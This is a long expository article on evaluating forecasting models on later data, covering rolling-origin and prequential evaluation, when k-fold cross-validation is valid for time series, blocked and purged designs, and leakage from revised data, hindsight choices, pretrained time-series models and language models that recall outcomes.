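Economists had a similar surprise in 1983, when Meese and Rogoff published *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*. Several theories explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income and interest rates, and models based on these theories fitted 1970s data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff tested the models on the dollar's rates against the German mark, Japanese yen and British pound, and on a trade-weighted average of the dollar's rates.

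In "Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies" (1983), Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to data up to late 1976 and forecast exchange rates up to a year ahead. Then they added one month of data, re-estimated the coefficients and forecast again. The benchmark was a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. None of the models consistently did better than this benchmark.

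Meese and Rogoff gave the models an advantage by supplying the actual later values of money supply, income and the other inputs, whereas Armstrong and Grohman had forecast theirs. The models therefore failed even with information that no forecaster could have had. The poor scores alone did not show whether the theories were wrong or the relations between the variables had changed, but they did show that a good fit had been weak evidence for the models. Comparison with a random walk on later data became a standard test for new exchange-rate models.

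### Dawid's prequential approach

Statisticians developed the same procedure while working on how to choose a model. Hjorth and Holmqvist (1981), in *On Model Selection Based on Validation*, compared models for forecasting air pressure 6 to 24 hours ahead and temperature 6 hours ahead. Their version of cross-validation accounted for the main effects of selection, so that the selection would not inflate the chosen model's score. In 1982, Hjorth proposed "forward validation", which scores a model on successive observations after fitting it only to earlier ones.

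In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), Philip Dawid based a general theory of statistics on successive prediction. He called the approach "prequential", a combination of "predictive" and "sequential". The procedure in the slides for his *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* amounts to rolling-origin evaluation with a horizon of 1 and a step of 1, but the forecasts can be probabilities and can come from a person or a model.

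A common way to score probability forecasts is to take the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The sum of these losses has a useful property:

$$-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)=-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The total loss depends only on the probability that the successive forecasts together assigned to the whole sequence, and a higher probability means a lower loss.

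Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. One model treats the coin as fair, so it gives this sequence a probability of $1/16$, or 0.063. Another model estimates the chance of heads before each toss as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). It gives the four outcomes probabilities of $1/2$, $2/3$, $1/4$ and $3/5$, which multiply to $1/20$, or 0.05, so the fair-coin model scores better. If the analyst had instead fitted the chance of heads to all four tosses, the estimate would have been $3/4$ and the sequence's probability 0.105, higher than the fair-coin model's. Scoring successive forecasts removes this advantage, because the adjustable model has to predict each toss before learning from it.

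Dawid contrasts prequential testing with cross-validation in the tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis*. In k-fold cross-validation, two cases can each help to predict the other in different rounds, whereas in a prequential test only the earlier case can help to predict the later one.

Dawid and Vovk write in *Prequential probability* that a measure of a forecaster's performance should depend on the forecaster's strategy only through the forecasts actually issued, not through what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Dawid calls this the weak prequential principle. It lets us compare two forecasters fairly without assuming anything about how nature produces the data, but the resulting score describes performance on one particular sequence.

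Dawid's slides give an example, to which numbers are added here for illustration. Suppose a process has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and any two values have a correlation of 0.64. One way to produce such a process is to draw a single offset with a standard deviation of 8, add it to every value, and then add independent noise with a standard deviation of 6. If the offset is 8, the observed values cluster around 108. An analyst who treats them as independent will eventually estimate a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 6. These estimates are wrong for the process as a whole but right for forecasting the next value in this sequence, so the prequential score will be excellent. If the process started again with a new offset, the same forecasts could be badly wrong, and the analyst could not have learned from the first sequence how much the offset can vary.

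### Data streams, trading and a common framework

Prequential evaluation suits data streams, where new cases arrive continuously, as when a bank checks card payments for fraud. Under the test-then-train scheme, the model predicts each new case, and once the outcome is known, the prediction is scored and the model learns from the case. The analyst therefore does not need a separate test set. Dawid also links the theory to online learning, in which a program combines the predictions of several forecasters as new outcomes arrive.

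A plain average of all the losses over a long stream can hide the model's current accuracy. If a model gets 50% of its first 1,000 cases wrong and 10% of the next 1,000, its overall error rate is 30%, although its current rate is only 10%. The average reacts just as slowly when a good model starts to fail. Analysts therefore often average only the latest cases or give them more weight.

A trading rule has settings, such as the number of days in a moving average, and a search through enough settings will usually find one that would have made money in the past. Robert Pardo's *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems* (1992) presented walk-forward analysis as a check against this. The trader picks the best setting on one stretch of data, say January to March, and records the profit it makes in April. Then the trader picks again using February to April, tests on May, and so on. Only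 the results from the test months count. Forecasters would call this a sliding window with tuning inside each training window.

By the end of the twentieth century, many researchers were testing forecasts on later data, but their methods varied and they often described them poorly. Tashman (2000) reviewed the practice and found that nobody had formally analysed the choices involved, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. The review set out those choices, including fixed or rolling origins, updating or refitting, and the type of training window. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, refitting and more than one test period. Few forecasting programs at the time could run such tests adequately.

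Tashman also argued that the results of forecasting competitions would generalise better to other series if organisers described their groups of series precisely and made the series similar within each group but different between groups. A company could then look up the results for series like its own, which it cannot do with an average over 1,001 mixed series.

In machine learning, the method is also called "forward chaining", as in Packt's tutorial. The term has an older, unrelated meaning in AI, where a rule-based program starts from known facts and repeatedly applies its rules to derive new ones.

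## When is it better than ordinary cross-validation?

Rolling-origin evaluation tends to estimate future error better than k-fold cross-validation when the process behind the data is changing. When the process is stable and the model predicts a series only from its own past, k-fold cross-validation can be at least as accurate, even though it trains some models on data from after the test period.

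The main argument for cross-validation is that it uses all the data. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, contrast it with forecasters' usual practice of reserving the end of each series for testing, which avoids problems with dependence and change over time but makes less use of the data. Suppose a series has 200 observations. Ten-fold cross-validation fits each model to 180 of them and produces 200 test errors. Holding back the last 30% leaves 140 observations for fitting and produces 60 errors, all from one period. A rolling-origin evaluation that starts at the hundredth observation produces 100 one-step-ahead errors, but fits its first model to only half the data.

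### Why k-fold can work for a time series

In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argued that k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, if the errors are uncorrelated. The reasoning below is for a stationary series and squared error.

1. Turn the series into a table. The row for time $t$ has the previous $p$ values as its inputs, $x_t$, and $y_t$ as its outcome.
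2. Suppose these inputs include every past value that matters. Then $y_t=g(x_t)+\varepsilon_t$, where $g$ is the true relation and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, that nobody could predict from earlier values.
3. Leave out row $t$ and fit the model to other rows, which gives an estimated relation $\hat g$. The squared error on the row left out is

$$(y_t-\hat g(x_t))^2=\varepsilon_t^2+2\varepsilon_t\big(g(x_t)-\hat g(x_t)\big)+\big(g(x_t)-\hat g(x_t)\big)^2$$

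4. Average over all rows. The first term comes to about $\sigma^2$, whatever the model. The last term measures how far the fitted relation is from the true one. If the middle term averages zero, cross-validation estimates the noise plus the model's own error, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

Dependence between neighbouring values does little harm here because the inputs already account for it. March sales depend on February sales, but the March row includes February sales as an input. Only the March noise is left unexplained, and the other rows should contain no information about it.

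The argument fails if the model omits a past value that matters. Part of what the model treats as noise then carries over from row to row, so the rows next to a test row reveal some of it. A flexible model can exploit this and score better than it would in a real forecast. The argument also requires a stationary series. In the retail example, the regression on recent months' sales was autoregressive, but it still did much worse on later years than on random months because sales were growing. Hyndman wrote in *cross validation for time series* (R-bloggers, 2016) that cross-validation applies to any model whose inputs are past values of the series, which is too broad without these two conditions.

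Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that the middle term does not generally average zero even when both conditions hold. Unexpectedly high sales in March are also an input in the April row. If that row is in the training data, the fitted relation depends partly on the March noise, so $\hat g$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are not independent. Lusompa shows this for a model with one past value, fitted to data generated by a process of the same form. The bias can differ between models, so it can also change which one looks best.

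The middle term does average zero for the last row in the table, because all the training rows come before it. The same is true at every origin of a rolling-origin evaluation with a horizon of 1.

Lusompa does not calculate the size of the bias, but notes that it disappears as the record grows. Simulations suggest it is often small. Bergmeir and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single test on the last part of the series, provided the model suited the process. So Lusompa's result weakens the theoretical case for cross-validation more than the practical one.

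### Testing the errors for correlation

An analyst can check the condition on the errors by fitting the model and testing whether its residuals, the errors on the training data, are correlated over time. A common choice is the Ljung-Box test. It combines the residuals' correlations at several lags into one number:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{r_j^2}{n-j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of residuals, $r_j$ is the correlation between residuals $j$ periods apart, and $m$ is the number of lags. A large $Q$ has a low p-value, which means correlations this strong would rarely arise if the errors were uncorrelated.

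The R function documented in Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar* runs k-fold cross-validation on neural-network autoregressions and reports this p-value with the scores. A low value indicates that the model has missed some structure in the series. Caceres and Hyndman advise against using the scores in that case, because the scores may understate the true error. In Hyndman's example, five-fold cross-validation on the Canadian lynx series gives a p-value of 0.45, so the test finds no evidence of a problem. The estimate is still imprecise, because the MAE averages 630 furs with a standard deviation of 230 across the five folds.

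The p-value also depends on the length of the series. In *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, Hyndman points out that we should expect residuals to fail the test given enough data, since no model is exactly right. A short series may pass because it has too few observations to detect a correlation that matters. Even a correct pass applies only to the existing record, and the relation between past and future values may change later.

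### Blocks and gaps

Several variants of cross-validation reduce the dependence between training and test data. Blocked cross-validation divides the series into $k$ consecutive blocks and tests on each in turn. With 100 observations and five blocks, one round tests on observations 41 to 60 and trains on the other 80. Only the test observations at the edges of the block, 41 and 60, are then right next to training observations.

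Adding a gap on each side of the test block solves that problem. With a gap of five observations, the same round trains on observations 1 to 35 and 66 to 100. Financial analysts call similar gaps "purging" and "embargo".

The version with gaps grew out of h-block cross-validation, which tests on one observation at a time and removes $h$ neighbours on each side from the training data. Racine showed in 2000 that this method is inconsistent, meaning that it may not find the best model even with unlimited data (recounted in Schnaubelt, 2019, *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*). Racine's alternative, hv-block cross-validation, tests on a block of $2v+1$ observations with a gap of $h$ on each side, moving the block forward by one observation each round. This takes $n-2v$ rounds for a series of length $n$, so Bergmeir and Benítez used a version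 with only $k$ separate blocks to reduce computation. Researchers often call that version "hv-blocked" too.

Modified cross-validation keeps the random folds but removes the neighbours of every test observation from the training set. This can leave very little to train on. If a random test fold contains 20 of 100 observations and the analyst removes five neighbours on each side of each one, only about eight training observations remain on average.

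Blocks and gaps address the dependence between training and test data, but most rounds still train on data from both before and after the test block. Those rounds therefore do not measure how well a model predicts from past data alone.

### Results on real and simulated series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, argued that earlier studies had favoured cross-validation by comparing many folds with a test from one origin and by using stationary series, most of them artificial. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore compared 11 estimation methods on 62 real series and three simulated stationary processes. The real series had 949 to 3,000 half-hourly, hourly or daily values of quantities such as water consumption, river flow, air pollution and share prices. Each simulated process generated 1,000 series of 200 values.

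They used each method to estimate a model's one-step error from the first 70% of each series. Then they refitted the model to all of that 70%, measured its actual error on the last 30%, and ranked the methods by how close their estimates were to the actual error. The main results are for Cubist, a rule-based regression model, and two other kinds of model led to similar conclusions.

Four of the methods were random, modified, blocked and hv-blocked cross-validation. The other seven always tested on later data than they trained on:

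- Holdout trained on the first 70% of the estimation data and tested on the rest.
- Repeated holdout picked ten origins at random. At each one it trained on the preceding stretch, equal to 60% of the estimation data, and tested on the next 10%.
- Three methods moved forward through ten blocks, with an expanding window, a sliding window, or an expanding window and a gap of one block before the test block.
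- The remaining two moved forward one observation at a time, with an expanding or a sliding window.

On the simulated series, no approach was always best. The block-by-block forward methods ranked first on an autoregressive process. On a moving-average process, where each value depends on the latest random shocks, they ranked last and cross-validation did best. The differences were small on a seasonal process.

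On the real series, the ranking of methods depended on stationarity. Random cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series, followed by repeated holdout. On the 31 non-stationary series, holdout and repeated holdout were the best, and random cross-validation was among the worst. Repeated holdout ranked first over all 62 series. Cross-validation generally underestimated the later error, while the methods that preserved time order tended to overestimate it.

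Repeated holdout is close to a rolling-origin evaluation with randomly chosen origins, so its success supports testing from several origins. The block-by-block methods also use several origins but were less accurate overall, and a likely reason is that their early models have less training data. The first is trained on only a tenth of the estimation data, whereas every model in repeated holdout is trained on 60%, closer to what the final model will have. An analyst can avoid much of this problem by starting the origins later.

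The results on the 31 stationary series are weaker evidence than results on 31 independent series would be. Nine of them are aerospace share prices from the same four years, so they may have favoured the same methods for the same reasons. The main finding, on non-stationary series, held up in a later version of the study that used 174 series, where repeated holdout again gave the best estimates on the non-stationary ones (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021, *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*).

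### How much drift, and how much data?

Real series differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how much change makes cross-validation unreliable. Schnaubelt instead simulated autoregressive processes with 10,000 observations each, in which one feature changed at a controlled rate. Schnaubelt used the first 80% of each series to estimate a model's error in eight ways, then compared the estimates with the model's actual error on the last 20%.

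The table shows results for linear regression and five of the eight methods. The error is the share of variance the model leaves unexplained. Each figure is the mean squared difference between the estimated and actual error over 1,000 simulations, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Both expanding-window methods use ten origins. One tests each model on the next block, and the other tests it on all later data in the first 80%.

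| Process | Random k-fold | Blocked k-fold | Expanding, next block | Expanding, all later data | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.087 |
| Coefficients vary in a cycle | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.339 | 0.487 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| Coefficients drift at random | 2.605 | 2.241 | 1.581 | 1.196 | 0.944 |
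| Mean drifts at random | 2.302 | 0.972 | 0.933 | 1.349 | 0.980 |

Cross-validation was best when the process was stationary and when its coefficients rose and fell in a cycle, so non-stationarity alone does not rule it out. It did much worse when the coefficients changed without returning to earlier values. A drifting mean mainly harmed random cross-validation, because training observations close in time to the test points indicate the current level of the series. Blocked cross-validation removes most of these observations and was about as accurate as the best forward methods.

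Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model with one past value. Let $\phi_{\text{train}}$ and $\phi_{\text{test}}$ be the coefficients of the process at the time of training and testing, and let $n$ be the number of training observations. Leaving out a smaller correction for change within the training period,

$$R^2\approx\phi_{\text{test}}^2-(\phi_{\text{test}}-\phi_{\text{train}})^2-\frac{1-\phi_{\text{train}}^2}{n}$$

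The first term is the best possible score. The second is the error from drift, and the third is the error from estimating the coefficient with limited data. If the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4, drift adds 0.01 and estimation adds $0.75/n$. These are equal at 75 training observations, but at 1,000 the error from drift is about 13 times as large. Cross-validation gives each model more training data, which helps most when the estimation error is large. Forward tests can better reflect the drift that will affect the final model.

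In Schnaubelt's simulations with 10,000 observations, most methods performed similarly as long as the coefficients shrank by less than about 6% over the whole series. Forward methods were best for declines between about 6% and 18%. Beyond that, a single test on the last 10% of the series was best, because the most recent data resembled the future most closely. When Schnaubelt fixed the decline at 10% and shortened the series, cross-validation became the most accurate below about 2,000 observations. Cerqueira and colleagues had found that length had no noticeable effect in simulations of up to 3,000 observations, but their simulated processes did not drift.

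These thresholds apply to one kind of drift and one model. When the task was only to predict whether the series would rise or fall, the forward methods became clearly better than cross-validation only after a decline of about 15%. In practice, an analyst also does not know the rate of drift in advance.

Schnaubelt also tested the methods on S&P 500 shares, with models predicting whether a share would beat the median share that day. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, random cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points on average. Blocked cross-validation understated it by 0.41 points, and the expanding window tested on all later data understated it by 0.17. These differences matter because models for this task are typically right only about 54% of the time, 4 points better than guessing. Some of the optimism under random splits may arise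 because related shares move together and a random split puts some of a day's shares in the training data and others in the test data.

### Estimating error and choosing a model

A method can estimate errors badly and still choose the right model. Suppose two models will have errors of 10 and 11. One method estimates 8 and 9, which are both too low but in the right order. Another estimates 10.9 and 10.7, which are closer to the true values but make the worse model look better. A bias that affects all models equally does no harm when choosing between them, but random variation in the estimated differences between models can change the choice.

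Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested how well ten estimation methods chose among 50 autoregressive models on 3,111 series. The methods picked the model that later proved best only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But the chosen model's error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's, evidently because many of the 50 models were almost equally good. The difference was considerably larger on short series, where estimates vary more by chance. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, warn that theoretical results for large samples do not account for this variation. These large-sample results support both ordinary cross-validation and the versions designed for dependent data, so they do not settle which is better for a short record.

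### Random splits and time-based splits in machine learning

Many machine-learning data sets are tables of separate, dated cases, such as loan applications or restaurant orders. Researchers often split these tables at random, even when the process that produces the cases changes over time. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 data sets from earlier benchmarks. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based split. They assembled eight large data sets with timestamps, on tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times.

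To see whether the split affects comparisons between models, they made three time-based and three random splits of each data set, with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They compared four models: XGBoost, which combines decision trees; two versions of the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network; and TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training cases when it makes a prediction. The models performed worse overall on the later test data, and their ranking changed. XGBoost's advantage over the simple networks shrank on six of the eight data sets. Under random splits, TabR beat the basic network on two data sets and XGBoost on the weather data. Random test sets were therefore misleading about both how accurate the models would be on later cases and which would do best.

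Even when a model is tested on the newest data, a random split can be better for choosing the validation data, which are also used to decide when to stop training a neural network. TabReD trains on the oldest data, validates on newer data and tests on the newest. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same test sets but divided the earlier data between training and validation at random. The resulting models did better on the test sets by 2.17% on average across 11 methods, with gains ranging from 0.73% to 4.30%.

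Cai and Ye attribute this partly to training lag. When the newest data are used only for validation, the model is trained on older cases that resemble the test period less. In experiments with three of the methods, removing the lag while keeping the same validation and test data improved performance by 1.62% on average. The gain was largest, at 2.19%, for ModernNCA, which looks up similar training cases and so benefits from having recent ones. Such models may therefore perform poorly on TabReD partly because of how the benchmark splits the earlier data.

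They call the other cause validation bias. If the validation data come immediately after the training data but the test data come much later, researchers choose a model that performs well under a small change and then test it under a larger one. Reducing this mismatch while keeping the training and test data fixed improved performance by 0.59% on average.

Results varied much more from run to run with random validation splits, and the standard deviation of the scores rose by 154% on average compared with TabReD's split. Cai and Ye therefore designed a split that trains on the newest data and validates on the oldest, with a similar time gap between training and validation data as between training and test data. It improved performance by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. Validating backwards in time works if the data change at a fairly even rate, so that they differ about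 as much going back in time as going forward. In one comparison, performance was 0.91% lower than when validating on later data, but this loss was smaller than the gain from removing the training lag.

These findings concern how to train and choose a model, and Cai and Ye still needed later test data to show that the random split had helped. Much of the measured gain came from training on recent cases. An analyst can also include those cases by choosing the settings on a time-based split and then refitting the model to all the data up to the origin. With a neural network, the analyst has to fix the length of training before refitting, because no validation data remain for deciding when to stop.

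## How can information from the future still leak in?

Leakage is the use in training, tuning or inputs of information that would not have been available at the origin. It can happen even when the rows are in date order. A row's date usually records when something happened, but the figure in it may include later corrections or come from a calculation that used data from the whole period. Later information can also enter through the analyst, who knows what happened after each origin, or through a pretrained model, whose training data may include it.

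### Scaling, feature selection and regime labels

Many models work better when their inputs share a common scale, so analysts often subtract a series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they do this once for the whole record, every model in the evaluation uses a mean that includes future values. The series in the worked example (10, 12, 11, 13, 14, 13, 15, 16) has a mean of 13, but its first four values average only 11.5. The simplest forecast always predicts zero on the scaled series, which converts back to 13. Its errors from the four origins are 1, 0, 2 and 3, so its MAE is 1.5. The expanding mean, which is the same forecast without the leak, had an MAE of 2.44. Analysts can avoid this leak by computing the mean and standard deviation from the training window at each origin.

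Selecting inputs on the whole record causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst has 60 months of data and 1,000 candidate inputs, none of them related to the outcome. By chance, the strongest correlation will be about 0.4. The test months contributed to that correlation, so the selected input will seem to predict them too. The analyst should therefore select inputs within each training window, as in nested tuning.

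Analysts of financial markets often add an input for the current regime, such as calm or turbulent. A hidden Markov model can estimate the probability of regime $k$ at time $t$ from the data up to that time (the filtered probability) or from the whole record up to its end, $T$ (the smoothed probability):

$$\text{filtered: } P(z_t=k\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\qquad\qquad \text{smoothed: } P(z_t=k\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$$

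Suppose calm and turbulent regimes each have a 90% chance of continuing to the next day, and large price moves occur on 40% of turbulent days and 10% of calm days. If the probability of turbulence today was 10% before a large move, the filtered probability after the move is 31%. If there is another large move tomorrow, the smoothed probability for today rises to 56%. A model that used the smoothed probability to forecast tomorrow's move would have some information about that move. Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, adds that even filtered probabilities leak future information if the analyst estimated the regime model's parameters or scaling on the full period.

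### Purging and embargo

An outcome, which machine-learning researchers call a label, can leak future information if it takes several periods to complete. Suppose an analyst uses sales from the latest three months to predict total sales over the next three, and dates each case by the month-end at which the forecast would start. If the origin is 30 June 2019, training on every case dated May or earlier would use sales figures that were not yet known. The label for 30 April includes July sales, and the label for 31 May includes July and August sales.

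Purging means dropping training cases whose labels overlap the test period. An embargo is a further gap after the test block. It is used in designs that also train on later data, such as blocked cross-validation. The table shows both applied to a test block of six cases.

| Cases dated | Labels cover | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 March 2019 | Up to June 2019 | Training |
| 30 April and 31 May 2019 | May to August 2019 | Dropped by purging |
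| 30 June to 30 November 2019 | July 2019 to February 2020 | Test |
| 31 December 2019 and 31 January 2020 | January to April 2020 | Dropped by purging |
| 29 February to 30 April 2020 | March to July 2020 | Dropped by a three-month embargo |
| From 31 May 2020 | From June 2020 | Training, in blocked cross-validation only |

The embargo lasts three months here because the inputs for February, March and April 2020 include sales from the test period. If the test period's effects last longer than that, the embargo should be longer too.

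In this example, blocked cross-validation removes seven training cases to test six. The loss grows with the length of the labels. With daily data and labels that cover 250 trading days, purging removes 249 cases on each side of a test block, or almost two years of data. A rolling-origin evaluation loses only the 249 cases before the test block. These are the most recent cases, which matter most if the process is drifting, but keeping them would make the test unrealistic because a real forecaster would not have had their labels. scikit-learn removes them only if the analyst requests a gap.

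### An outcome window in the wrong place

Overlap can also distort the outcomes used to score the forecasts. *corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such an error in an earlier study of correlations between financial assets. The actual correlation should be calculated from a window of returns that starts after the origin, but the faulty test used a window that ended near the origin.

The study's naive benchmark was persistence, which assumes that recent correlations will continue. If its forecast on day 200 uses returns from days 141 to 200, and the outcome window covers days 146 to 205, the two windows share 55 of their 60 days. The forecast is then scored largely against the same returns used to make it. Persistence looked decisively better than a real forecasting model in this faulty test, but the result reversed when the correct window was used.

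Nguyen then wrote software that always starts the outcome window after the origin, but the analyst still has to check which data the forecasting method uses.

### Data as first published

Official statistics often change after publication. An agency might publish January's job growth as 150,000 on 7 February and revise it to 180,000 on 7 March. A forecaster on 28 February would have had only the first figure, but a file downloaded today would contain the latest one. Economists call each published version a vintage.

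Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, explains how to rebuild the data as they stood at each origin. The method uses ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of past data vintages, which records the first date $v$ and last date $u$ on which each value was current. At origin $o$, the analyst uses the value for which $v\le o\le u$. The inputs of each training case must also come from the vintage available at that case's own origin, even if better figures have appeared since.

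The outcome needs a date too, because predicting the first published figure is a different task from predicting the revised one. Ahmed scores predictions of both the first figure and the value in force 180 days later. A model can't train on the 180-day value until those 180 days have passed, so the most recent months have no such labels.

Ahmed tested the procedure on two simulated monthly series, with 24 origins each. When an autoregressive model received later revisions as inputs, its MAE for the 180-day value fell from 0.75 to 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance. For the first published value, the MAE rose from 0.98 to 1.17, so leakage does not always make a model look better. A likely reason for the rise is that revisions remove early reporting errors, which help predict the next first release. Ahmed has not yet run the procedure on real economic data, where the effect may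 differ in size. A series may also have entered the archive after several revisions, so its earliest recorded value may not be the first one published.

### Designs chosen with hindsight

Suppose an analyst picks today's ten largest companies and tests a trading rule on their shares from 2015 onwards. Some of these companies are among the largest because their shares rose during the test period, so even a poor rule may look profitable.

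Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, found similar problems in a review of 18 studies of trading systems that use language models. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by the highest return during the test period. FinCon considered only shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, which nobody could have counted in advance. CryptoTrade's developers justified their choice of assets with market values from June 2024, although they tested the system on periods in 2023. The review does not estimate how much these choices raised the reported returns.

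Nested tuning cannot prevent leakage through what the analyst already knows. Someone who designs a retail model in 2026 and tests it on data from 2020 may include an input for pandemic restrictions, which few people would have thought of in 2019. The best protection is to fix the whole design before looking at the final test period, but this is hard when the main events of that period are already well known.

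### Time-series models that have already seen the test period

An analyst can refit an ordinary model at each origin using only the data available at that time, but this is rarely possible with a pretrained model. Developers train a time-series foundation model once, on a very large collection of series, and it then forecasts new series without further fitting. Moving the origin back shortens the model's input history but does not change what the model learned in training.

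*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 data sets used to train or test 22 of these models. Only 6% had never been in any model's training data. For example, Lag-Llama was trained on Australian electricity demand data that were used as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM, so comparing all three on those data would be unfair. Such overlaps are hard to find because data sets circulate under several names and at several frequencies.

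Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included related series that cover the same dates. They describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which the training data excluded the metro but included bus, road and train traffic. When the other series ended before the test period, the mean absolute error for the metro was 439. When they continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower.

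Nearly all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tried a more mixed collection of 484 series, which included seven stock indices but not the S&P 500. They trained a small model on two versions, one with the indices ending in December 2019 and one with them continuing through December 2020, and used both models to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. During the crash and its immediate aftermath, up to 1 May, the model trained on the later data had an average MAE of about 190, compared with 217 for the other. It was more accurate in eight of ten runs, although the extra stock data made up less than 1% of the training observations. The two models were about equally accurate for the rest of the test period.

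Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, looked for direct leakage in released versions of Chronos and found little. They compared forecasts for 299 stretches of daily rainfall from US gauges, which they confirmed were in its training files, with forecasts for 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network and years, which were not listed in the training data. Chronos forecast the gauges in its training data slightly worse. After adjusting for how hard each group's rainfall was to predict, they estimated that training on a gauge's own record could have reduced the model's loss by at most 5–6%. However, the study would have reliably detected only a reduction of 11.5% or more.

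They also added copies of rainfall records to the training data of several models and continued training. Exact copies had a detectable effect after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in Moirai, which showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of a gauge's record only about once, which may explain why it gained so little. TimesFM also improved after training on close imitations of a test series, so the result for Chronos does not rule out a benefit from leakage in other models.

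The rainfall study is consistent with the experiments on indirect leakage because both groups of gauges recorded many of the same storms, so any benefit from training on those storms would largely cancel out in the comparison. It is still unclear how much indirect leakage improves the scores of the large models that people use.

### Language models that recall the outcome

Language models can learn outcomes from later news reports and commentary. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test for this by giving a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer that it does not know. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. The shares had risen by as much as 318% that day, after news of a government loan.

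Gao and colleagues measure recall by the combined probability of "up" and "down". This measure dropped almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data ended. Before then, the model's reading of news headlines predicted the next day's returns better where recall was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the relation between the model's reading and the return by about 32%. This extra predictive power was no longer detectable in 2024.

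Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after the origin does not fully stop the leak. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models, using about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The models did much better on questions settled before their training data ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

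Some of the remaining gap may come from legitimate background knowledge rather than leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so the models could not have learned the answers. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions because their background knowledge was more up to date. Comparing scores before and after a training cutoff therefore mixes the effects of leakage and legitimate knowledge. Li and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence of leakage by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on later questions, but DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge may account for part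 of the late-2024 difference.

Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden rise in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually. Another option is to compare the model with one whose training data ended before the test questions were settled. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. That does not rule out leakage on older questions, because the outcomes of recent events may not have been widely reported by the time training ended.

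A partial memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie show that if leaked information moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the probability it would have had without the leak to the outcome, it removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the Brier loss. For example, a leak-free forecast of 60% for an event that happened has a loss of 0.16. Moving it halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts the loss by 75%, to 0.04.

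Web search can leak outcomes even to a model that never learned them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined Google results restricted to pages from before each question's cutoff date. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one directly revealed the answer. Some pages had been updated since their listed dates, and others linked to newer stories. In a forecasting test, the Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that leaked heavily.

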